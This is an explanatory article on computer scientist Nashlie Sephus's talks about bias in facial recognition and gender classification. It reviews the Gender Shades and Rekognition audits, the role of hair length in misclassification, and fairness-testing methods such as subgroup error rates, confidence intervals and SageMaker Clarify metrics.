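# Nashlie Sephus's talks on bias in computer vision and facial recognition

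## Who Nashlie Sephus is and what her talks respond to

Nashlie Sephus is an American computer scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Since 2019 she has worked on testing the company's face technologies for bias, meaning that they make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. She explains this work in podcasts, interviews and conference talks. The product most often at issue is Amazon Rekognition, an image analysis service that software developers pay to use in their own applications. It can find the faces in a photograph, estimate a person's gender or age, and compare one face with others.

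Sephus took up this work during a public argument over such products. Outside researchers had shown in 2018 that commercial systems mislabelled darker-skinned women's gender far more often than lighter-skinned men's. A follow-up study in 2019 reported the same pattern in Rekognition.

### Career

Sephus earned a degree in computer engineering at Mississippi State University in 2007 and a PhD at Georgia Tech in 2014. Her field was digital signal processing, the mathematics of extracting information from signals such as sound, and her dissertation was on separating and recognising the sounds in a piece of music. She told ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, that the same techniques work on speech, images and video. She also described an early encounter with bias around 2007, when she was an intern at Delphi, a company that made car radios. Her colleagues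 used her voice to test a voice-dialling system because it kept getting certain numbers wrong in her southern accent.

While finishing her doctorate, Sephus wrote the first prototype for Partpic, an Atlanta startup, and later became its chief technology officer. Users photographed a screw or bolt next to a penny, and the software identified the part and calculated its size from the coin's width. Amazon bought Partpic in 2016 and hired Sephus and ten of her colleagues, according to The Institute (2021), the magazine of the engineering association IEEE. She worked on visual search for shoppers until 2019, when she moved to AWS. That August she told CodeNewbie, a podcast for people learning to program, that she had joined the AI ethics team a few months earlier for a new initiative called "Fairness and Faces". The job involved public relations and public policy as well as machine learning, because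 members of Congress were interested in regulating the technology and often used Amazon as their example. By 2024 her team was testing AI models across all of AWS. She therefore speaks with inside knowledge of how Amazon tests its products, but also as an employee of a company whose product the critics had singled out.

### Talks and interviews

Her account of bias in face technologies comes mainly from these appearances:

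- CodeNewbie, 19 August 2019 (the date on Metacast's *How do you create visual recognition software ethically and responsibly* (2019), a podcast listing). The audience is new programmers, and the subjects are her career, Partpic and the new fairness initiative.
- A workshop talk in 2021 at CVPR, the main annual conference for computer vision researchers.
- A tutorial in 2021 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. ICML's *Responsible AI in Industry* covered explainability, fairness and privacy in commercial systems. Sephus, in *Fairness-aware ML*, gave the overview of fairness.
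- The profile in The Institute, September 2021, for IEEE members. It covers her career and her evaluation of Rekognition.
- An article for Georgia Tech alumni, 2021. Herseim, in *Inside Bias in A.I*, interviews Sephus and other researchers about where bias comes from.
- Slides for AI for Good, a programme of the United Nations' telecommunications agency, 2022. Sephus (2022), in *Responsible AI in Practice*, deals with how organisations can test for bias and with related issues such as privacy.
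- ACM ByteCast, October 2024, for computing researchers and practitioners. This is a long interview about her career, the face work and data quality.

Two of the web addresses are misleading about dates. The alumni article's address suggests 2023, but Herseim writes that Amazon's moratorium on police use of its software, which dates from June 2020, happened "last June". The address of the AI for Good slides suggests June 2021, but the slides have a 2022 copyright line and one includes a count of the features AWS added during 2021.

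Sephus also discussed fairness in an undated AfroTech podcast interview, *Dr. Nashlie Sephus on the Future of AI*. Web and news searches found no talk or interview of hers on the subject from 2025 or 2026, so ByteCast is the most recent statement of her views.

### Face detection, face analysis and face recognition

Early in the AI for Good slides, Sephus shows three newspaper headlines from 2019. They cover San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, the use of Flickr photographs of children in a face database, and a claim that "facial recognition AI" cannot identify trans and non-binary people. The last headline concerns software that guesses gender, which is a different task from recognising someone. Much of the public argument does not distinguish between such tasks, although they fail in different ways.

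Face detection means determining whether an image contains a face and where it is. It typically fails by missing a face altogether. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who co-wrote both studies described below, experienced this as a student at MIT. Herseim recounts that face-tracking software did not detect Buolamwini until she put on a white mask.

Face analysis means guessing attributes such as gender, age or expression from a detected face. One such task, gender classification, labels a face male or female, and the systems in the best-known audits offered only those two labels. It does not identify the person.

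Face recognition establishes a person's identity by comparing their face with one or more stored faces. A phone compares its user with a single enrolled owner. A police search may compare a surveillance image with a large collection of photographs. Police use came up in the CodeNewbie interview when the host raised a New York Times report on police cameras in Detroit and the higher number of false matches for African Americans.

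A customer may use one service for all three tasks, but a test of one task does not measure the others. A system that labels gender correctly could still mistake one woman for another.

### Confidence scores, thresholds and matching errors

Face systems usually calculate a confidence score with each result, which estimates how likely the result is to be correct, commonly on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. In face recognition, the score rates how similar two faces are. The system, or the customer using it, discards results that score below a cut-off called the threshold. Two photographs that score 0.92 would match at a threshold of 0.90 but not at 0.95.

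A face recognition system can mistake two different people for the same person, called a false match, or fail to match two images of one person, called a false non-match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Which error matters more depends on the use. A phone that does not recognise its owner is an inconvenience, as Herseim points out, while a false match in a police investigation can contribute to an arrest.

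Testers express these errors as rates:

- false match rate = false matches ÷ comparisons between different people
- false non-match rate = false non-matches ÷ comparisons between images of the same person

A small false match rate can still produce many errors in a large search. If a system makes one false match in every 100,000 comparisons between different people, searching for someone against a million photographs of other people will produce about ten false matches on average. The rate may also differ between groups at the same threshold, so a setting that works well for one group can produce more false matches for another.

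Gender classification involves no matching, and its basic error is a wrong label. Thresholds still affect the measured error rate, because a tester can count every label or leave out those with low confidence.

### Gender Shades, 2018

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii. Buolamwini was then at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft Research. They audited the services from outside, submitting photographs as any customer could and comparing the results with labels they already had.

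They first needed better test images. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a benchmark for gender classification, 86.2% had lighter skin. A classifier could do well on either benchmark while failing on people who hardly appeared in it.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with a high proportion of women, from countries towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist provided the final skin type labels on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Women made up 44.6% of the benchmark and darker-skinned people 46.4%.

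The tests took place in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each service labelled wrongly.

| Service | All | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The overall figures hide most of the disparity between groups. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of each service's errors. Breaking down the results by gender or skin type alone would also have hidden part of the disparity. Face++, for example, was almost perfect on darker-skinned men, so nearly all its errors on darker faces were on women.

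Poor photographs could have explained the pattern, since the European images tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African images, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The pattern remained, and Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and nobody else. This is good evidence that image quality was not the full explanation, though it does not identify the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that darker skin might go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were scarce in the training data.

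They also did not establish what was in that training data. The imbalance they measured was in the two public benchmarks, although Herseim writes that they found the training data to be largely male and lighter-skinned. The companies had not disclosed what images they used for training.

In the audit, IBM's system returned a confidence score with each gender label. These scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Microsoft and Face++ returned only the label, so their customers could not set aside doubtful cases.

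### The 2019 audit of Amazon Rekognition

On ByteCast, Sephus recalled Gender Shades as finding disparities in commercial services "including Amazon", but the 2018 study did not test any Amazon product. In the follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) examined whether publicly naming companies had led them to improve. They ran the parliamentary photographs through the three original services again on 21 August 2018, and added Amazon's Rekognition and a service from a smaller company, Kairos. They chose Amazon after news that it was promoting its face technology to law enforcement.

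Rekognition mislabelled 8.66% of the faces overall. For darker-skinned women the error rate was 31.37%, or about 85 of the roughly 270 in the benchmark. It was about 7% for lighter-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. Kairos mislabelled 22.50% of darker-skinned women.

The three companies in the first audit had all released new versions by then. Microsoft had reduced the gap between its best and worst groups from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, Face++ from 33.7 to 3.6, and IBM from 34.4 to 16.7. Amazon's result in August 2018 was therefore similar to its competitors' results from the year before. The audit included no earlier measurement of Rekognition, so it could not show whether Amazon had been improving.

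The choice of confidence threshold can greatly change a measured error rate. IBM ran a similar test on its new version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the outside auditors found 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score above 99%, so its figure applies to a customer who discards uncertain results. The auditors had counted every label, as would a customer who accepts whatever the system returns.

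Amazon disputed the Rekognition findings. Both audits measured gender classification in software from 2017 and 2018, and IBM announced in 2020 that it was leaving the facial recognition market, so the audits' figures are not estimates for products on sale today. The figures do explain why Sephus was given her assignment. She told ByteCast that she was called to the face team to investigate, that the team reduced the disparities, and that the cause was hair length, which they had not expected.

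## How she explains the accuracy gaps

Sephus attributes accuracy gaps to several causes. In 2019 she told CodeNewbie that bias can enter through the data, the labels, the algorithm and the testing, and she referred listeners to a talk on the subject by Pietro Perona, a colleague at Amazon. Her examples, mostly from her own work, illustrate how an error can arise but do not measure how much of any gap it accounts for. Her claim about hair length can be compared with published research because it names one cause for one disparity.

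### Images

A machine learning model finds patterns in example images and applies them to new ones. Sephus often uses the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to explain that the model makes mistakes if the examples do not represent the images it is used on.

Her simplest example is from Partpic. From some angles a carriage bolt looks much like a hex bolt, so the software needed enough detail to tell them apart. The team photographed parts from many angles and in different lighting, because the pictures on the web were too few and too poor. Sephus told CodeNewbie that the amount of data needed depends on how similar the categories are. A model needs less detail to tell cars from trucks than to tell one manufacturer's logo from another's.

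In Sephus's example with faces, the problem starts in the camera. In talks she shows a screenshot of herself on a video call with a sunny window behind her. The camera turns her face into a silhouette, though it usually works fairly well for her lighter-skinned colleagues. Face software cannot use detail that the camera failed to record, so training it on more darker-skinned people would only partly solve this problem. The comparison illustrates the problem but is not a controlled test, since the window, the camera and the distance may also have differed between calls.

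### Labels

Developers usually train and test a model on images that people have labelled. On ACM ByteCast, Sephus recalled that in 2019 her team examined datasets already on the market and found missing data and annotations that were "just flat out wrong". Any company that used those datasets would have built the errors into its products. She did not name the datasets or say how many labels were wrong.

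A model trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers, and wrong labels in the test data can make a correct answer count as an error or an error count as correct. If the labels are less reliable for one group than for another, the measured gap between the groups will also be wrong.

Some labels have no clear right answer. Sephus gives the example of "short hair", a relative term that two annotators may apply differently unless someone gives them a rule. Gender is harder still, and she asked Herseim whether developers should detect it at all if software can only do so visually and in binary terms, given the effect on transgender and non-binary people.

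### Algorithm and testing

Sephus says less about the algorithm itself. In her interview with Herseim, she gives the example of a gender classifier that relies on a narrow set of variables and does not account for women with short hair. This can happen unintentionally. If most women in the training images have long hair, the model will tend to use hair length as a clue to gender, and that clue fails for women with short hair.

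Testing determines whether developers notice such failures before customers do. Sephus's example is the car system that her colleagues at Delphi tested with her voice. She could not get it to dial her own number or her mother's, which led her to ask who the designers of such systems have in mind.

A good test result can also go out of date. Sephus said on ACM ByteCast that a new version of a model may perform worse for groups that the previous version handled well. Conditions can change after release, which developers call model drift, and a system can then show a bias it did not have at launch.

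### The hair length claim

Sephus says hair length caused the disparity that her team was called in to investigate after the outside audits of gender classification. She presents this as a lesson about biases that developers "wouldn't even know to test for". She gives no figures for Rekognition and does not describe the tests that led to this conclusion.

Sephus claims that hair length was a confounding variable, a factor that varies with the attribute under study and may be the real cause of an apparent effect. If a classifier often mislabels women with short hair, and short hair is more common among the darker-skinned women in a test set than among the lighter-skinned women, the classifier will score worse on darker-skinned women even when skin tone has no effect on its accuracy.

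**Hypothetical example: a gap caused only by hair length**

A classifier correctly labels 92% of long-haired women and 75% of short-haired women, whatever their skin tone. The two skin-tone groups differ only in how many women have long hair.

| | Long hair | Short hair | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 75 | 90.3% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 75 | 81.8% |

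An audit would find a gap of 8.5 percentage points between the groups if it reported only the overall figures, but no gap if it compared women with the same hair length.

### Hair length in IBM's classifier

The accuracy figures in the hypothetical are real ones for darker-skinned women. They come from *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, by Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018). The researchers, most of whom worked at IBM, tested the gender classifier that IBM offered in August 2018 on their own near-copy of the parliamentary benchmark from Gender Shades. They noticed that 29 of the 33 darker-skinned women whom the classifier had labelled male had short hair. They then sorted all the women by hair length.

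| | Accuracy, short hair | Accuracy, long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% | 72% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% | 46% |

Short hair was associated with more errors in both groups and was more common among the darker-skinned women. Both facts support Sephus's explanation. But unlike in the hypothetical, a gap remains between the groups when hair length is the same, at 15 points for short hair and 7.5 for long hair.

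The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the accuracy gap hair length explains. Weighted by the share of women with each hair length, accuracy is about 80% for darker-skinned women and 95% for lighter-skinned women. If the darker-skinned women had short hair only as often as the lighter-skinned women, their accuracy would rise to about 84%. By this estimate, the difference in hair length accounts for a little over 4 of the 15 points. The estimate is rough partly because the published numbers are not fully consistent. For instance, 29 errors among the short-haired, darker-skinned women would mean an accuracy of about 81% rather than 75%.

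Muthukumar and colleagues also tested skin tone by itself. They lightened the skin in photographs of darker-skinned women, changed nothing else, and ran the classifier again. They did this in two ways, with a simple change in brightness and with a slower method that gave more realistic results. Most scores hardly changed. Of the 212 women, five went from misclassified to correctly classified after the brightness change, and nine did after the more realistic one. The researchers concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. That is fair as a description of the average, but the nine women were about a quarter of those the classifier had originally got wrong.

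Finally, they trained new classifiers on images cropped to show only the face, without hair. One correctly labelled 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women. Another, which used a more modern method of extracting facial features, correctly labelled 75% to 82% of darker-skinned women and 95% to 98% of lighter-skinned women, depending on its settings. Since the gap persisted without hair in the images, they concluded that hair length was "not the driver" either.

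This conclusion goes further than the experiment, which shows only that a classifier can have the gap without using hair. IBM's commercial classifier received the whole photograph, and the hair length table suggests that it did use hair. The results better fit an explanation in which both hair length and something in the face contribute to the gap.

Muthukumar and colleagues trained another classifier on photographs of celebrities, then searched for the smallest part of an image that would produce the same label by itself. The search picked out the lips, eyes and cheeks for women, often with visible makeup, and the nose and forehead for men. A classifier that has mostly learned from celebrities of European descent wearing makeup could well do worse on other women, but the researchers did not measure how much of the accuracy gap this would explain.

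### Amazon's experiment with synthetic faces

Photographs of real people make it hard to separate such causes, because skin tone, hair, makeup and face shape vary together. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, tried to avoid this by creating faces that differed in chosen attributes only. All four researchers had an affiliation with AWS, and one was Perona, whose talk Sephus had recommended. They worked as follows:

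1. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. People then rated each face for gender, skin tone, hair length, age and other attributes.
2. From these ratings they calculated which changes to the numbers alter each attribute. They corrected for side effects, because at first shortening the hair also made a face look more masculine.
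3. They produced 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set contained every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, with other features as constant as possible.
4. Five people rated each attribute of every new face. The ratings, rather than the generator's settings, served as the correct answers.
5. They removed ambiguous and unrealistic faces, and also children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

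They used these images to test two gender classifiers that they had trained on public datasets. On real parliamentary photographs, both classifiers followed the familiar pattern of doing worst on darker-skinned women. On the synthetic faces, both still had higher error rates on women with shorter hair, but changing the skin tone made no consistent difference.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then estimated the effect of each attribute with the others held constant, using logistic regression:

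log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₇x₁₇

Here p is the probability of an error. Each x is 1 if the face has a certain attribute, such as short hair, and 0 if it does not. Each b is the change in the log odds of an error when the face has that attribute. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

This is close to what Sephus describes, and it comes from her own company, but it does not confirm her account of Rekognition because the researchers chose not to test commercial systems. They also acknowledged that they could not fully control the faces. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, and making a darker-skinned face look female tended to add earrings, a feature nobody had rated.

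The result is also hard to apply to real people because changing only the skin tone of a synthetic face keeps the shape of the lips, cheeks and eyes roughly the same. Muthukumar and colleagues suspected these features of causing errors on women of African descent. A classifier could therefore pass the synthetic test for skin tone and still perform worse on darker-skinned women.

Balakrishnan and colleagues write that almost none of the lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary benchmark have short hair, whereas Muthukumar and colleagues put the figure at 46%. Both teams used close copies of the same set of politicians, so they probably defined short hair differently. Sephus's warning about relative labels therefore also applies to the evidence for her own claim.

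Even if hair length fully explained the disparity, it would still be harmful, because short-haired, darker-skinned women would still get wrong labels. If short hair is more common among darker-skinned women, they would also get more wrong labels as a group. The explanation does suggest a different fix, which is to add short-haired women of every skin tone to the training data, as Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend, and not only more darker-skinned women.

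### Hairstyle in face recognition

None of these experiments involved face recognition, and Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that extending their method to it is not straightforward. Hair also matters in face recognition, but differently.

Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology*, studied why recognition systems make more errors on women than on men. They tested two research systems and one commercial system on police-style photographs of white and African American people and web photographs of Asian celebrities. In all three sets, women's faces took up less of the image on average because their hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face and because their faces were smaller.

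To test whether this mattered, they masked the outer part of every image and then paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed about the same area of face. In both police-style sets, the false non-match rate for women was then equal to or slightly lower than the rate for men. In the celebrity set, the gap narrowed, then narrowed again when they balanced the images for makeup. They did not retrain any of the systems.

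In gender classification, short hair on a woman can cause the system to misclassify her gender, whereas in recognition, hair causes errors by hiding part of the face. Hairstyle also explains only one kind of recognition error. False match rates generally remained higher for women after the matching. Albiero and colleagues found that the systems tended to rate two different women as more alike than two different men, and they suspect that differences in face size and shape cause this.

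The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests recognition algorithms from many developers, had reported a similar pattern in 2019. According to Albiero and colleagues, NIST found that women consistently had higher false match rates and often, though not always, higher false non-match rates. NIST did not analyse the causes. Its 2019 figures describe algorithms that are now at least seven years old, so they do not measure current products. Albiero and colleagues compared women with men within each racial group, so their research does not explain differences between groups, such as the false matches of African Americans mentioned in the CodeNewbie interview.

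### FHIBE

More recent evidence comes from the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in November 2025. According to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*, it contains 10,318 images of nearly 2,000 people, all of whom consented and were paid. The labels include pronouns and skin tone, which the participants reported themselves, as well as hairstyle, lighting and pose. Alice Xiang, who led the project, said in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that such labels let developers look beyond demographic groups for the associations that lead to biased results.

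The supplement to the project's *Nature* paper, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), includes a test of three published face recognition models. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs that each model accepted at a false match rate of 0.1%. Skin types follow the Fitzpatrick scale.

| Model | She/her | He/him | Darkest skin (type VI) | Lightest skin (type I) |
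|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 60 | 82 | 83 | 60 |
| ArcFace | 87 | 98 | 98 | 83 |
| CurricularFace | 97 | 99 | 99 | 94 |

All three models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, though the gap was only two points for the most accurate model. Accuracy was lowest for the lightest-skinned people, the opposite of what the gender classification audits found, but that group had only 69 members, so its figures are uncertain. In face detection, an older model called MTCNN did worst on the darkest skin, while another, RetinaFace, performed almost equally on all skin types. The direction of a gap can therefore change from one task to another.

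The findings on hairstyle partly support Sephus. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reported that some models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and that FHIBE pointed to the greater variety of their hairstyles as a factor. In *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, Xiang told Biometric Update that models that process both images and text often associate long hair with she/her and short hair with he/him. So the association Sephus describes in a 2019 face product also appears in a newer kind of model.

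Her example of the backlit video call gets less support. Lighting made very little difference on average across the tasks in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. But that average combines all skin tones, so it could hide a problem that mainly affects darker faces against a bright background.

The FHIBE results are observational, as noted in the supplement, and have the same weakness as the parliamentary photographs. For example, several models did better on images from Angola than on images from Morocco. The people in the Angolan images were closer to the camera, with more of their bodies visible, which probably explains the difference better than nationality does. A link between hairstyle and accuracy could likewise have another cause.

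The labels are uncertain too. When Sony's experts checked samples of the labels, agreement on hairstyle was 0.77 for one data supplier and 0.83 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on skin tone was only 0.53 and 0.48.

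## How she proposes to find and reduce the gaps

Sephus describes a cycle in which a team checks the data, tests the system on specific groups, fixes what the tests reveal, tells customers what remains, and tests again after every change. The fullest outline is in her 2022 slides for AI for Good, and she explained several of the steps on ACM ByteCast. Before any testing, the team has to identify the product's goals, work out whom it affects and choose a definition of fairness. She also warns that if the people at one end of the process ignore the rules, they can spoil everything that follows.

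### Checking the dataset and its labels

In the slides, Sephus lists questions to ask about any dataset:

- How did someone collect it, and where did the data come from?
- If it contains people, did they know about it, and did they consent?
- How do the dataset's owners answer for the consequences of its use?

These questions do not measure accuracy, and a dataset collected with everyone's consent can still leave out whole groups. But knowing where the images came from can help to explain who is missing. A collection of celebrity photographs, for example, will contain many faces with makeup and few that are badly lit.

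The next check is on the labels. On ACM ByteCast, Sephus advises using a diverse group of annotators, training them properly, checking that they agree with each other and looking for wrong labels. Annotators who share an assumption can still agree on the wrong answer. The low agreement on skin tone in FHIBE suggests that training has limits too.

### Testing by subgroup

Sephus recommends comparing error rates for intersectional subgroups, groups defined by two or more attributes. On ByteCast she said that "the deeper you dig, the more you'll find," and gave the example of women in the US who are not native English speakers.

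In an example from her slides, a tester who looked only at marital status would find no disparity, because the married and single groups each have 7 positive outcomes and 9 negative ones. But when she splits both groups by employment, two of the four subgroups each have 7 positive outcomes out of 10, and the other two each have none out of 6.

Testing every subgroup is difficult because the number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are added. Two genders, six skin types, four age bands and two hair lengths make 96 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 faces would have about ten in each. Sephus acknowledges that teams are short of time, money, staff and data, and recommends that they set priorities according to how customers will use the product. A company selling a door-entry system might therefore start with the groups most likely to be locked out.

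Her part of the 2021 ICML tutorial included experiments on gender classification. They used two sets of face photographs: PPB2, named after the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, and FairFace, a public dataset designed to be balanced by race. The experiments split the faces by hair length and used a confusion matrix, a table that compares the correct labels with the system's labels:

| | System's label: female | System's label: male |
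|---|---|---|
| Correct label: female | correct | woman labelled male |
| Correct label: male | man labelled female | correct |

This split separates two kinds of error that a single accuracy figure combines. If a classifier treats long hair as a sign of a woman, it should label short-haired women male and long-haired men female. If it simply handles some photographs badly, there is no reason to expect that pattern. Using two datasets also makes it less likely that the result comes from some peculiarity of politicians' portraits. Because the photographs are of real people, the split cannot prove that hair causes the errors.

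### Error bars

One lesson in Sephus's slides is to take "confidence scores/thresholds and error bars" into account when measuring bias. Error bars show how far a measured rate might be from the true rate because the sample is small.

**Hypothetical example: one test, two groups**

A company tests a gender classifier on 1,040 faces and reports an error rate of 5.4%. A disaggregated evaluation, which reports the error rate for each group separately, gives different results.

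| | Faces | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.8–6.5% |
| Group B | 40 | 6 | 15% | 7.1–29.1% |
| Overall | 1,040 | 56 | 5.4% | |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better on small samples than the simplest textbook method:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured error rate, n is the number of faces and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

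The overall figure is close to group A's because group A makes up 96% of the test. Group B's error rate is three times group A's, and the intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The size of the gap is much less certain. Group B's true rate could be only slightly higher than group A's, or more than four times as high.

If the system had made four errors on group B's 40 faces instead of six, the group's interval would be 4.0–23.1%, and the company could no longer rule out equal error rates. With 60 errors on 400 group B faces, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to 11.8–18.8%. The company would therefore learn more by adding people from group B than by adding another thousand from group A.

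The intervals account only for sampling error, not for wrong labels, and they are too narrow if many of the photographs show the same few people.

Confidence thresholds can also mislead if a tester discards more uncertain results for one group. The remaining results could then have similar error rates even though the system often gives that group no usable answer. A fair report would include the share of results discarded for each group.

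### Choosing which errors to reduce

A team also has to decide which difference between groups it wants to remove. Sephus's slides name three possible criteria, which have standard definitions in research on fairness:

- **Equality of opportunity** requires that people who should get a positive result have the same chance of getting it in every group. For a phone's face lock, this means equal false non-match rates. It does not limit false matches.
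- **Demographic parity** requires that the same share of each group gets a positive result. In gender classification, it would mean labelling the same share of each group female, which makes sense only if the groups really do contain the same share of women.
- **Fairness through unawareness** means not giving the model the sensitive attribute. It offers little protection with photographs, because a face image usually contains clues to gender and skin tone.

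For face recognition, the choice also involves the threshold. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* suggests a similarity score of 95 for verifying someone's identity, where an impostor might try to get in, and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos.

In principle, a developer could set a different threshold for each group to equalize error rates. However, AWS advises customers to keep their policies consistent across groups and warns that inconsistent thresholds could produce unfair outcomes. In her slides, Sephus also rules out building separate models for separate groups because, she says, this is illegal in the United States. She names no law there, and the claim is probably too broad, since US discrimination law mostly applies to particular kinds of decision, such as lending and hiring. She prefers to improve one system for everyone.

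### Fixing the cause

Giving a model the same amount of training data for each group does not guarantee the same accuracy. On ByteCast, Sephus illustrated this with a workshop exercise on handwritten digits, in which the model kept confusing ones with sevens. The participants added training examples of only those two digits, and she said performance on the other digits did not get worse.

She calls this equity rather than equality, because some groups need more data than others to reach the same result. Ones and sevens look alike, so a model needs more examples to tell them apart, just as Partpic's software needed more detail to separate similar bolts. AWS's *Learn how Amazon SageMaker Clarify helps detect bias* makes the general point that an algorithm can favour some groups even when the training data is well balanced.

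This is why testing comes before data collection. A team that collects equal numbers of examples from every group before testing may spend money on groups the system already handles well. Testing shows where extra examples might help.

The digits exercise is a simple case, however, because everyone agrees on what a seven is and nobody's rights depend on the answer. Sephus gave no error rates for it. Extra examples would not correct wrong labels or recover detail that a camera failed to record, and she describes finding the root cause of bias as technically hard in her slides.

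### Bias that she considers acceptable

Sephus does not expect developers to remove every gap. She told ByteCast that it is very difficult to get equal error rates across every group, and that "often it's fine to have biases as long as you're transparent about it". She thinks the seller should explain what the product is for, what it is not for, what data the company tested it on and how to get the best results. She considers the remaining bias usually acceptable if it is not "unwanted".

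She did not define "unwanted" in the interview, but her slides suggest that it means harmful, because they define fairness in terms of "harmful disparities" in performance between groups. They also include a question about how a team will minimise both the use of a service on groups for which it works poorly and the harm to those groups. This is a stricter standard than disclosure, because a company could publish a high error rate for darker-skinned women and still fail to meet it.

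Disclosure also helps software developers more than the people whose faces the software analyses. A developer who reads about a weakness can choose another product or add a human check, but the people being analysed may not know that the developer is using the software.

### Retesting each release

Sephus's slides contrast machine learning with ordinary software in three ways:

| | Ordinary software | Machine learning |
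|---|---|---|
| How developers specify it | In human language | With datasets |
| Testing by customers | Customers do not expect to test | Customers should test |
| New releases | Same or better on all inputs | Same or better overall |

If an update made a calculator add two numbers wrongly, its developers would call this a bug, even if the update had fixed many other sums. Retraining a machine learning model on examples can change its answers on inputs that nobody meant to affect. Ordinary software updates also break things, so the difference is in what customers can reasonably expect.

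Suppose a new version of the hypothetical classifier above makes 40 errors on group A instead of 50, and ten on group B instead of six. The overall error rate falls from 5.4% to 4.8%, so the company could truthfully announce an improvement, but the classifier has become less fair to group B, whose error rate has risen from 15% to 25%. A tester can run both versions on the same faces and list those that only the old version labelled correctly.

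Sephus therefore wants fairness testing throughout a product's life, with continuous monitoring and a plan for handling problems. Customers share this work because the company cannot test the service on every customer's photographs.

### SageMaker Clarify

Two Amazon products put parts of this procedure into practice. One of them, SageMaker Clarify, is for customers who build their own models on SageMaker, AWS's machine learning platform. AWS announced it on 8 December 2020 at its annual conference, re:Invent. According to TechTarget's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify aims to mitigate bias in machine learning* (2020), Sephus, then an applied science manager, said in the keynote session that Clarify could help people understand why a model makes a particular prediction.

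Clarify can check a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. The simplest measure, in AWS's *Class Imbalance (CI)*, compares the sizes of two groups:

CI = (nₐ − n_d) ÷ (nₐ + n_d)

Here nₐ and n_d are the numbers of examples in groups a and d. A result of 0 means the groups are equal in size, and 1 means group d is absent. AWS says a model may perform worse on a small group because it tends to fit the larger group even when that makes it fit the smaller one less well, and because it may learn quirks of the small group's few examples instead of general patterns.

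The formula can be applied to the benchmarks that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, with lighter-skinned people as group a:

| Benchmark | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0.72 |
| IJB-A | 79.6% | 20.4% | 0.59 |
| Pilot Parliaments Benchmark | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.07 |

Another measure, the difference in proportions of labels (DPL), compares how often each group has a particular label. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* defines each group's proportion as the number of its members with the positive label divided by its total number. DPL is one proportion minus the other:

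DPL = nₐ⁽¹⁾/nₐ − n_d⁽¹⁾/n_d

The superscript (1) marks examples with the positive label. If "female" is the positive label, about 43.5% of lighter-skinned people and 45.9% of darker-skinned people in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark have it. The DPL is therefore about −0.02, which is close to balanced.

Both measures are quick to calculate, but they would not have revealed most of the problems Sephus describes. They treat every label as correct and every photograph as equally clear. They also compare only the groups a user has chosen and labelled. A dataset with no column for hair length could get perfect scores for gender and skin tone while containing hardly any short-haired women.

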